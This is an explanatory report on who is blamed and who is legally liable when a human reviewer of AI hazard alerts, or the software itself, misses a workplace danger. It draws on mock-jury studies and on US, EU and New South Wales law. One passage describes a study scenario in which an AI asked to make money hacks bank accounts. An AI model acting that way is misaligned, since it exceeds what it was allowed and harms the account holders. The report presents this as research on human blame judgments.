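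The reviewer's choice to confirm or dismiss an alert means little if the reviewer has only four seconds and a blurred image, or if managers reprimand anyone who dismisses one. It also means little if the detector is so accurate that the reviewer should never disagree with it, as in the dairy. The reviewer's score would be near zero in all these cases, but the remedy differs. If only 31% of alerts are true and the reviewer still confirms nearly all of them, the factory should find out what prevents the reviewer from judging them, and provide more time, a better image or clearer permission to dismiss. If nearly all alerts are true, these changes would still leave the reviewer little to decide, so the factory could send the warnings directly and move the supervisor to independent checking.

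## Whom observers blame when a warning is missed

After an accident, colleagues, investigators and jurors form their own view of who was at fault, and they may blame a reviewer whose judgment hardly affected the outcome. No published experiment appears to have tested whom people blame when an industrial hazard detector or its reviewer misses a hazard. The closest evidence comes from studies of workplace robots, radiologists, bank employees and drivers. People mainly blame the human in some of these studies and blame the machine in others.

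### Accidents with robots at work

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan of North Carolina State University had 164 people read about workplace accidents and assign blame to a worker, a robot and the surroundings. The worker operated the robot in some stories and only monitored it in others, according to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved*. When the worker operated the robot, people mostly blamed the worker.

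Accounts differ on how much people blamed the robot when it was autonomous. According to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous*, they usually blamed the robot. ISHN's *A workplace accident?* is more careful, reporting that people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human worker, and a non-autonomous one almost as little as the surroundings. If so, autonomy greatly increased the robot's share of the blame, but people still blamed the worker at least as much.

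The worker's job changed along with the robot's autonomy, so either change could have shifted the blame. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) changed only the machine's label. Their 145 participants read short accident stories from 24 settings. In one, a metal rod carried by either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" pierces the shoulder of a car-plant worker who is repairing a conveyor belt. Calling the machine a robot increased the blame it received by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and a second experiment found a similar increase of 0.35.

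Blame on the manager responsible for health and safety barely changed (0.03 points, 95% CI −0.08 to 0.15). Participants rated the manager and the robot separately, so they could blame the robot more without blaming the manager less. A factory therefore shouldn't expect people to blame its safety manager less because it calls its cameras "autonomous".

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 US residents stories from medicine and war in which an AI program, a robot or a person caused harm. The stories described the AI or robot as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". People held the supervisor more responsible when the system was supervised than when it was autonomous. They held every other party in the survey, such as the manufacturer, more responsible when the system was autonomous.

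If the survey's result carries over to the forklift factory, observers would blame the supervisor more and the software's supplier less when the supervisor reviews alerts than when the software warns workers directly. Some of that shift is fair, since a supervisor who decides on every alert has more influence than one who doesn't. The survey can't show whether blame shifted more than the difference in influence justified.

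### Two mock trials of a missed brain bleed

In the robot stories, the machine itself usually injured someone. A camera that overlooks a pedestrian injures nobody directly, and the closest tests of that kind of failure come from radiology. In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published a study in which 1,334 adults acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, and answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Chance decided which of five versions they read. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

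| What the jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "all clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overruled a correct AI, the share of readers who blamed the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. Blame did not reliably fall when the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist. Each version had only about 130 readers, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to 12 points, and the drop from 56.3% to 50.0% is well within that range.

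In the brain-bleed case, telling jurors the error rates helped the radiologist by 24 points when the AI had flagged the bleed and by 16 points when it had missed it. In the cancer case, the gains were 6 and 7 points, which could be chance. Disclosure is therefore a promising defence, but only the brain-bleed case supports it well.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure well but the 1% figure less well, because an AI that is wrong in only 1% of its all-clear results sounds nearly perfect. Perhaps jurors concluded that a bleed that such a good system missed must have been very hard to see.

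In the forklift example, 69% of the software's alerts are false, an even worse record than the one the jurors heard about. A reviewer who dismissed a true alert could cite that record, but only if the factory had kept it and someone presented it on the reviewer's behalf.

The jurors also judged a single alert that they knew to be correct. The forklift reviewer dismisses far more false alerts than true ones, but only a dismissed true alert can lead to an injury and a lawsuit. A reviewer who worries about blame therefore has good reason to confirm every alert. The drivers would then get all the false alarms again, delayed by the review. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the same incentive for radiologists, who find it too risky to disagree with the AI and so put patients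 through unnecessary follow-up tests.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group's next study, suggests one way to reduce this penalty. In it, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with symptoms of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, while in the other, the radiologist had first read it without the AI. Of the 142 people who read about the single reading, 106 (about 75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who read about the double reading.

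AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 53% is close to the result when no AI was involved. The earlier reading seems to have removed most or all of the extra blame for overruling the AI, even though this radiologist missed the bleed twice.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports one suggested reason, which is that a single reading looks like passive deference to the AI. This explanation fits poorly, because the radiologist had just overruled the AI. A simpler explanation is that two readings look more careful than one. The experiment can't show which is right, because the radiologist in the second version read twice and also did the first reading before seeing the AI's result. A third version, with both readings after the AI's result, would separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of reading before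 the AI.

The difference matters for industry because looking twice at the evidence for a slow gas leak is easy, while judging every image before the software does would greatly increase a reviewer's work. The study measured blame, not accuracy, so an employer could adopt double reading, face fewer successful claims and still miss just as many hazards. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein presents double reading as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk.

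Both studies asked participants one yes-or-no question about one person, so they could not blame the hospital or the company that supplied the AI. Participants also did not discuss the case with other jurors or hear lawyers argue it.

In the preregistered study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 US mock jurors read about accidents with generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

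Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. Their counterparts in the factory would be the reviewer and the injured pedestrian. The effect could be much larger or smaller there, because a chatbot user starts a task while a reviewer responds to alerts.

### Human-AI teams in a bank

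The jurors knew what the radiologist had done wrong, but after many accidents it is unclear who made the mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such cases, with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit found that the pair had made a mistake, but the story did not indicate which partner was at fault. Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two partners, where 100 meant that the employee was fully responsible. In some versions they judged someone else, and in others they imagined being the employee.

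| Who judged, and the pair's mistake | Employee's share with an AI partner | Employee's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Observer, falsified financial information | About 65 | 51 |
| Observer, wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| Observer, discrimination | 64 | 55 |
| Imagined self, discrimination (first experiment) | 48 | 41 |
| Imagined self, loans too large to repay | 59 | 48 |
| Imagined self, discrimination (fourth experiment) | 56 | 45 |

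The employee's share of the blame was always higher with an AI partner, by 7 to 14 points, but observers disagreed more about the AI pairs. In the case of falsified information, the standard deviation was 23 points with an AI partner and 11 with a human one. The employee's average share with the AI partner was 65, but given that spread, a fair number of observers probably blamed mainly the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as more constrained than a person and therefore hold the person responsible. In their second experiment, an AI partner raised the employee's share of responsibility by 12.2 points. Observers rated the employee as more autonomous than the AI, and this statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. But they rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, on similar sliders, so some may have made the second answer match the first. How much of a mind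 observers saw in the AI didn't explain the effect.

It isn't clear that the employee's extra blame is unfair. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as neutral, which makes sense for two human coworkers. But if software can't be morally responsible, it is surprising that the AI still received about 35 points. The slider also didn't let participants blame the bank or the AI's supplier, so some may have blamed the AI because that was the closest they could get to blaming the company. The experiments show how people divide responsibility within a pair, but not whether the employee took blame that belonged to the bank.

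The researchers did not preregister the experiments, which left them freer to choose their analyses after seeing the data. However, all four experiments produced the same result, which makes a fluke unlikely, and the data are public. A bigger doubt is whether the result applies to industry, because a loan officer can usually take time to question the AI's suggestion, while a forklift reviewer has only seconds.

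### Drivers who could hardly have avoided the crash

Driving studies come closer to that time pressure. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described stories in which a car had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main one. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and the car killed a pedestrian in every story.

In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. This is somewhat like a reviewer dismissing a true alert, because one party is right and the other overrules it. People blamed whichever driver made the mistake, about equally whether that driver was a human or a machine.

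In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, much as a camera and a patrolling supervisor might both overlook someone. People blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in one experiment and 13 in another. They also blamed a machine main driver less when its standby was a person (57) than when it was another machine (68), although the main driver behaved the same way in both cases. These scores average the blame on the car and on the company behind it, so the human's presence seems to have reduced blame for the company as well as the car. In another experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the gap in blame between human and machine disappeared.

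Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. Press reports focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and colleagues say there turned out to be no evidence for this.

The blame may still have been deserved, because a standby driver might have had plenty of time to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked people about the driver's ability as well as responsibility. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and told its driver to take over at once. The driver didn't, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, choosing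 a podcast or reading the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to take control. Yet neither rating had a measurable effect on blame. The researchers estimated that the car received about 65 points less blame than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. These gaps did not shrink when the driver was less able to act.

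Blaming a driver who was reading the news may be reasonable, because the driver chose to look away and so caused their own inability to respond. The argument for blame is much weaker when the driver's mind wandered, since long supervision of a machine that rarely fails makes people's minds wander. Participants blamed both kinds of driver to a similar degree. Many reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected it to fail. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, blamed the driver less.

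Observers could apply the same reasoning to a reviewer who accepts the job of checking alerts, even if the employer designed the job so badly that nobody could do it well. Experience might soften such judgments. Of the 250 participants, 201 never or rarely drove a partly automated car, whereas a factory's workers may know well how hard it is to watch a screen all day.

### The moral crumple zone

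The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that an operator who takes the blame likewise protects the rest of a highly automated system. One of Elish's examples is aviation. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises Elish's argument that people kept blaming pilots as automation grew and hardly examined the automation itself.

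Porter and colleagues give two reasons why the operator might be blamed: the operator's failure to step in is the most visible cause of the accident, and the operator is often the easiest person to sue. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which applies the idea to military teams, notes that operators may have had to decide too fast, had the wrong information, or been slow to step in because the system had always worked. A supervisor with four seconds and a blurred image closely fits this description. The paper adds that such blame can injure the operator psychologically.

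The argument requires that observers blame the nearest human heavily, that this human had too little control to deserve it, and that the human's presence reduces the blame on others. There is good evidence that people blame the human heavily when a person and a machine fail together. Evidence that they do so regardless of how much control the human had comes mainly from Beckers and colleagues, and is strongest for the drivers whose minds wandered. The human's presence also reduced the blame on others, as machines with a human standby driver received lower blame scores, and Lima and colleagues found that people hold manufacturers less responsible for supervised systems.

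The radiology results support Elish's argument less than they might seem to. The radiologist could study the scan and made the final decision, so judging them more harshly for overruling a correct warning may well be fair. If automation always pushed blame onto the nearest human, the radiologist should also have fared worse with an AI that missed the bleed too than with no AI. If anything, the radiologist fared better with the AI (50.0%, against 56.3% without it).

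Other studies find that people blame the machine more. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants judged mistakes by either a human driver or an automated car, each driving alone. In experiments with 198 and 317 people, participants blamed the automated car somewhat more for the same mistakes. The researchers had expected people to make allowances for situations that are especially hard for machines, such as having to cross a line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Participants blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was unusual or complex, but they still blamed the machine more.

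The 50 participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) judged a case in which a user asked an AI system to make money and it did so by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user and rated it better able to foresee the result (68 for the AI, 38 for the user).

Professional investigators don't always blame the nearest human either. After the Marshall oil spill, where an analyst had wrongly dismissed the leak alarms, the accident report attributed the disaster mainly to organisational failures at the company. Investigators can examine training records and earlier inspections, while people who read a few paragraphs online can't. The moral crumple zone is best seen as a real risk when a person and a machine share a failure, though a thorough investigation can reduce it.

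### Why the results differ

Whether the machine acted alone explains much of the disagreement. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine acting alone with a human acting alone, and found that people blamed the machine more. Awad and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same car, and found that people blamed the human more when both had failed. Both findings could hold in a factory. People might blame an AI-only system that misses a pedestrian more than an unaided supervisor who does the same, but blame the supervisor more than the software when the two work together and both miss the pedestrian.

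Blame also depends on whether the machine acted or failed to act. The robot that pierced a worker's shoulder and the AI that hacked bank accounts caused harm directly, whereas a silent detector only fails to prevent it. In the driving study, people blamed a machine as much as a human for swerving into a pedestrian, but less than a human when both had let the car drive on. The number of drivers at fault also differed between these cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of inaction. Still, it gives some reason to think the robot studies overstate how much people would blame a detector for a miss.

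Blame may also depend on whether the human supervises the machine or acts independently of it. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied people and machines that acted independently, in three experiments with 628 participants. Participants blamed whichever had broken a rule or norm, human or machine, and blaming one reduced the blame they put on the other. Independent checking is closer to this arrangement than alert review is, so it might spread blame more evenly. But supervision can't fully explain why people blame the human more, because participants in the driving study did so even when the human was the main driver and the machine was on standby.

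Finally, the studies differed in the answers they allowed. On the bank study's slider, any blame taken off the AI went to the employee. In the robot-label study, participants could blame the machine more without blaming the manager less. The radiology jurors could choose between only two answers. Neither the slider nor the yes-or-no question included the company, so an employer can learn little from them about whether a reviewer draws blame away from it.

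### What an industrial experiment would need

A useful experiment would keep the accident the same and change only how the warning failed. For example, a forklift breaks the leg of a pedestrian who was standing behind a rack. In an AI-only version, the software raises no alert. In a human-only version, a patrolling supervisor overlooks the pedestrian. In a version with independent checking, both fail. Alert review, in which a person checks the software's alerts, needs at least three versions: the software raises no alert, the reviewer dismisses a correct alert after four seconds, or the reviewer dismisses it after several minutes. Comparing the last two would directly test whether people blame the reviewer less for having little time.

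Participants should rate blame separately for the reviewer, the truck driver, the pedestrian, the plant manager, the employer, the supplier and the software. They could then divide 100 points among only the people and companies, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, to show who would receive any blame placed on the software. Some participants should also judge the reviewer's decision without learning that anyone was hurt. If they are much more lenient, knowledge of the injury accounts for part of the blame.

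The stories should include what a real investigation would uncover, such as how many false alerts the reviewer had already handled that day and whether managers discouraged dismissals. They should also include a reviewer who can only confirm. Faas and colleagues found that people with a single option felt less responsible for a crash, but observers may still hold them responsible.

About 130 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 56% and 73% in the brain-bleed case. Testing six versions would require nearly 800 participants, and detecting smaller differences would require many more. It would be best to recruit factory workers and safety managers as well as the public, since colleagues and managers usually judge a reviewer long before any jury does.

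## Who is legally liable for a missed warning

When a forklift injures a worker, the employer usually has to answer to the safety regulator and insurance usually pays the worker, whether or not the warning system uses AI. The warning system mainly affects who else may have to pay and how strong the evidence against the employer is.

Suppose a truck breaks a pedestrian's leg in the factory. The software may have raised no alert, a reviewer may have dismissed a true alert, the alert may have come too late, or the employer may have assigned nobody to read the alerts. Four parties could be liable: the employer of both the pedestrian and the reviewer, the reviewer, the vendor of the software, and a separate company that owns the building. Their liability depends on rules that differ between countries and, in the United States, between states.

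### Employers' duties in the United States

The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a breach, the federal regulator, OSHA, must show that such a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. OSHA relies on this clause only when no specific standard covers the hazard. Its forklift standard requires drivers to slow down and sound the horn where something blocks their view, even if the employer has installed cameras.

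Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), guidance from a US law firm, explains that an employer cannot delegate its safety duties to a technology vendor or credibly argue that it was blameless because the system gave no alert. The firm gives the example of a crane in a warehouse, which the software might overlook because it is unusual there. Morgan Lewis sells advice on these risks, so it has some reason to stress them, but the Act places the duty on the employer and makes no exception for automated tools.

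OSHA fines employers, not workers, so the reviewer would not face an OSHA penalty. The site owner might, because under a long-standing policy OSHA can cite a company that controls a site even if only another company's workers were in danger.

### Workers' compensation and claims against vendors

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages without requiring proof of fault. In exchange, the employee usually cannot sue the employer. Most states extend this protection to co-workers, which would include the reviewer. The narrow exceptions generally require that the employer intended the injury or, in some states, knew it was substantially certain to happen. Carelessly dismissing an alert would not normally qualify.

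United Nations University's *Who Is Responsible for Workplace Injuries*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that liability for injuries involving AI is unclear and proposes that companies deploying automation contribute to a fund. For an ordinary forklift injury, workers' compensation already serves much of the fund's purpose, because it pays the pedestrian benefits whether the software, the reviewer or nobody was at fault. It is still unclear whether the employer's insurer can recover the money from someone else.

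The employer is protected only from lawsuits by its own staff. If the truck hits a delivery driver who works for another company, that driver can usually sue the factory for negligence, and the factory is generally liable for its reviewer's negligence too.

An injured employee can also sue the vendor, for instance over a defective design or a failure to warn about the software's limits. However, US courts have not settled whether software by itself counts as a product under the strictest liability rules. A single miss also proves little, because software with a 90% hit rate misses ten hazards in every hundred even when it works as described. The claim is stronger if the vendor promised 99%, or knew that the software failed in poor light and didn't mention it. The employee must also show that an alert would have prevented the injury, which is hard if they stepped into a truck's path two seconds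 before it reached them.

The contract between the vendor and the employer may limit what the employer can recover from the vendor, but it usually doesn't bind the injured employee, who never signed it. Some contracts require the employer to reimburse the vendor for claims that injured employees bring against the vendor. The employer can then have to pay for an injury even though the employee could not have sued the employer over it.

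### Stored alerts as evidence of knowledge

Hazard-detection software creates a record of what the employer could have known. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a system that repeatedly flags the same danger from moving equipment while work continues unchanged. An injured person could use the logs to argue that the employer knowingly tolerated the hazard, and could seek punitive damages where state law allows them. This argument is most useful to visitors and other companies' workers, because workers' compensation blocks most suits by the employer's own staff.

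The logs can also help OSHA, which has to show that the employer knew of the violation or could have known with reasonable diligence. A supervisor's knowledge generally counts as the employer's. If OSHA shows that the violation was wilful, the maximum fine is ten times that for an ordinary serious violation.

A long list of alerts can make an employer look more careless than it was. In the forklift example, 198 of the software's 288 alerts were false. A lawyer for the injured person could present all 288 as warnings that the factory ignored. The factory could reply that most were false, but only if someone had recorded which ones. It would have much more trouble explaining 40 true alerts from the same blind corner, because the manager had time to install a mirror there even if a reviewer didn't have time to act on any of the alerts.

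Changing the software's threshold also leaves evidence. If the factory raised it to reduce false alarms, an expert could later run an accident video through the software at the old setting and show the jury the alert the driver would have received. Morgan Lewis warns that lawyers may describe such changes as "willful blindness" if the employer did not document its reasons. A note written at the time, explaining that drivers had stopped responding to constant beeping, would be a reasonable defence.

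The law therefore gives factories a reason to avoid a useful test. A factory that first runs its detector silently, as the trucking company did, can measure whether the warnings help, but it also records people in danger without warning them. The legal risk seems manageable if the factory keeps all its existing precautions, sets a short trial period and acts quickly on any severe hazard it discovers. The workers are then at least as safe as they were before the factory installed the cameras.

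Storing no AI records is a poor solution. Morgan Lewis notes that opponents may accuse a company of destroying evidence if it deletes some AI records but keeps others, and that automated systems may overwrite data after an accident unless someone stops them. The employer would also lose evidence that most alerts were false, and one of the mock trials suggested that such evidence might make jurors more lenient. The factory should save the video, alert log, software version and settings immediately after a serious accident.

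### Employers' duties in the European Union

The EU's 1989 Framework Directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to work. Employers keep this duty when they hire an outside safety service, and workers' own duties don't reduce it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that the directive doesn't make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault.

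A separate directive on work equipment requires employers to take organisational measures to keep workers on foot out of the area where self-propelled equipment, such as forklifts, operates. If people have to work there, the employer must take appropriate measures to prevent injuries. A camera can be one of these measures, but a factory that relied on it instead of separating people from trucks would be in a weak legal position if the camera missed someone.

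Compensation depends on national law. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays the worker, who can usually sue the employer or a colleague only for causing the injury intentionally. The worker therefore usually could not sue a German reviewer who carelessly dismissed an alert, much as in the United States.

### Which detectors are high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. A hazard detector can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as evaluating workers or helping to run the electricity supply.

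The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended these rules. A safety component is now a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes two examples of safety components, a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell and an AI system that monitors gas and orders a shutdown. The draft also lists false negatives and delays as possible malfunctions, so a missed or late alert could count as a malfunction.

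The guidelines date from May 2026, before the amendments, and the European Commission notes that they are not binding. With that caution, the likely position is:

| Detector | High-risk? | Main rules and dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI camera that stops a machine when it sees a person | Yes, if the product needs an outside assessment | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, with added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
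| AI gas monitor that shuts down equipment in an explosive atmosphere | Yes, on the same condition | AI Act from 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in the public supply of gas, water, heating or electricity | Usually | AI Act from 2 December 2027 |
| AI camera used to rate workers' behaviour | Usually | AI Act from 2 December 2027 |
| Ceiling camera that only warns people and serves only safety | Probably not, unless it counts as a machine's safety component | General workplace safety law |

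The Act doesn't cover simple fixed-limit gas alarms, because they aren't AI. Annex III's list of utilities doesn't include oil pipelines, so software like Enbridge's would not fall under that heading even if it used AI.

The forklift factory's ceiling camera is a borderline case because it isn't part of any truck, but a vendor could sell it as a safety component for trucks. Its status under Annex III depends on how the log is used. The European Commission would exclude systems that serve only medical or safety purposes from worker monitoring. If the vendor also offers the log for performance reviews, the exclusion no longer applies. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

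### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Except for remote biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to confirm each output. A gas monitor could therefore shut down a process immediately, without waiting for a person to review the alert, as long as an operator can still intervene.

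Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it in the workplace. A reviewer who has four seconds per image and must also answer a telephone is unlikely to have the necessary support.

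However, the 2026 amendments moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's list where Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the international law firm Orrick, describes this as a reduction in the number of obligations. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risk in Europe, describes the stated aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them.

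Both descriptions are partly right. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's design rules, including Article 14. But the Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26. A truck maker will therefore have to make oversight possible, while the factory's duty to provide a competent reviewer must come from general workplace safety law. That law is probably broad enough, but it doesn't mention reviewers of AI alerts or how long to keep alert logs.

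Older designs may be exempt from the AI Act's rules for years. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A factory could buy a new AI gas monitor in 2030 that never had to meet Article 14, and Article 26 would not apply to the factory's use of it either.

### The new Product Liability Directive

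The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more for injured people than the AI Act, which does not provide compensation. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it was not negligent. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and the manufacturer remains responsible for defects in updates under its control. These rules apply to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026.

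The pedestrian still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds it or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such an injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. The design requirements due in 2028 could therefore help injured workers as well as regulators.

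Under the directive, if a defect and someone else's mistake, such as a reviewer's, together caused the injury, the manufacturer is still liable to the injured person for the full amount. The manufacturer may then recover some of that amount from the other party. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A pedestrian who was looking at a phone might therefore receive less, but a reviewer's mistake alone should not reduce the compensation.

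### New South Wales and digital work systems

New South Wales, Australia, has passed a law on digital systems at work. According to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, a summary by the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, a business must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that its use of such systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. The definition covers any algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform, so even a simple automatic gas alarm could qualify.

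The new NSW law on digital work systems may add little to an employer's liability for a missed forklift warning, because the existing duty already covered traffic in the aisles. Mondaq's *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems* quotes the responsible minister as saying that managers are responsible for the human impact when a business delegates tasks to a harmful algorithm. The new duty, however, falls on the business.

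A more practical change will let union officials who hold a safety entry permit require a business to help them inspect a digital system if they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. After an accident, they could ask how often the software had flagged the same corner and who had changed its warning threshold.

The law received assent on 18 February 2026, but as of June 2026, only the provisions on preparing guidelines for the inspection power were in force. SafeWork NSW says the rest will start at least a month after it publishes those guidelines.

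### The forklift accident in four versions

The table gives the most likely positions when the injured pedestrian works for the factory. Insurance pays the pedestrian in all four versions, so "liable" here means that a regulator could impose a penalty or that someone could recover money.

| What went wrong | Employer | Reviewer | Vendor | Site owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software gave no alert | Liable if other precautions were inadequate | Nothing to answer for, unless also assigned to patrol | Liable if a defect caused the miss | Liable mainly if it controlled the racks, lighting or cameras |
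| The reviewer dismissed a true alert | The alert is evidence that it knew of the hazard | May face discipline, but rarely has to pay damages | Has a good defence, unless poor design made the dismissal likely | Usually not liable, unless the reviewer worked for it |
| The alert arrived too late | Liable if it added a review step that the hazard left no time for | Has a good defence after deciding promptly | Liable if the software was unreasonably slow | Usually not liable |
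| Nobody was assigned to read alerts | In the weakest position of the four versions | There is none, though a manager may have to explain why | Depends on its instructions and marketing | Liable if the alerts went to its own control room |

When the software gives no alert, the cause of the miss matters most for liability. If the site owner's new racks blocked the camera, the vendor can point out that no software could have seen the pedestrian. If the view was clear, the vendor's test results become important. If the factory's safety staff wrote a rule that didn't cover people behind racks, the software worked as they had specified.

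The vendor's best defence is that its product gave a correct alert and a person overruled it. But with 69% of alerts false, the vendor could have foreseen that reviewers would start dismissing true ones. A blurred image, or a "dismiss" button that is easy to press by accident, would strengthen the case against the vendor. The reviewer's duties to the employer are a separate matter. An employer that discourages reviewers from stopping the trucks would have trouble justifying firing one for dismissing a true alert.

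Time stamps can help explain a late alert. Suppose the forklift was four seconds away, the software took half a second and the reviewer took three. The driver then had half a second to brake, instead of the three and a half he or she would have had if the alert had gone directly to the cab. The reviewer decided quickly, but the employer's choice to require review caused most of the delay. The vendor might share responsibility if it recommended live review for forklifts.

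If the employer assigned nobody to read the alerts, it ignored a working detector and could hardly claim that it had no way to know of the danger. The vendor has a strong defense if its instructions clearly required a reviewer, but a much weaker one if it advertised the system as working unattended.

If the injured person is a visitor, workers' compensation does not protect the employer, and the visitor can sue the factory directly over the reviewer's mistake. In most cases the factory or its insurer would pay, since a reviewer seldom has enough money to be worth suing. Regulators also tend to pursue companies, as they did after the Marshall oil spill.

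### A jury that divided fault between a driver and Tesla

The best-known US case in which a jury divided fault between a person and the maker of an automated system comes from driving, not industry. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (100 km/h). The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

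On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by the defence law firm WSHB, describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

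The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages make no sense when the jury considered the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, so the result may change.

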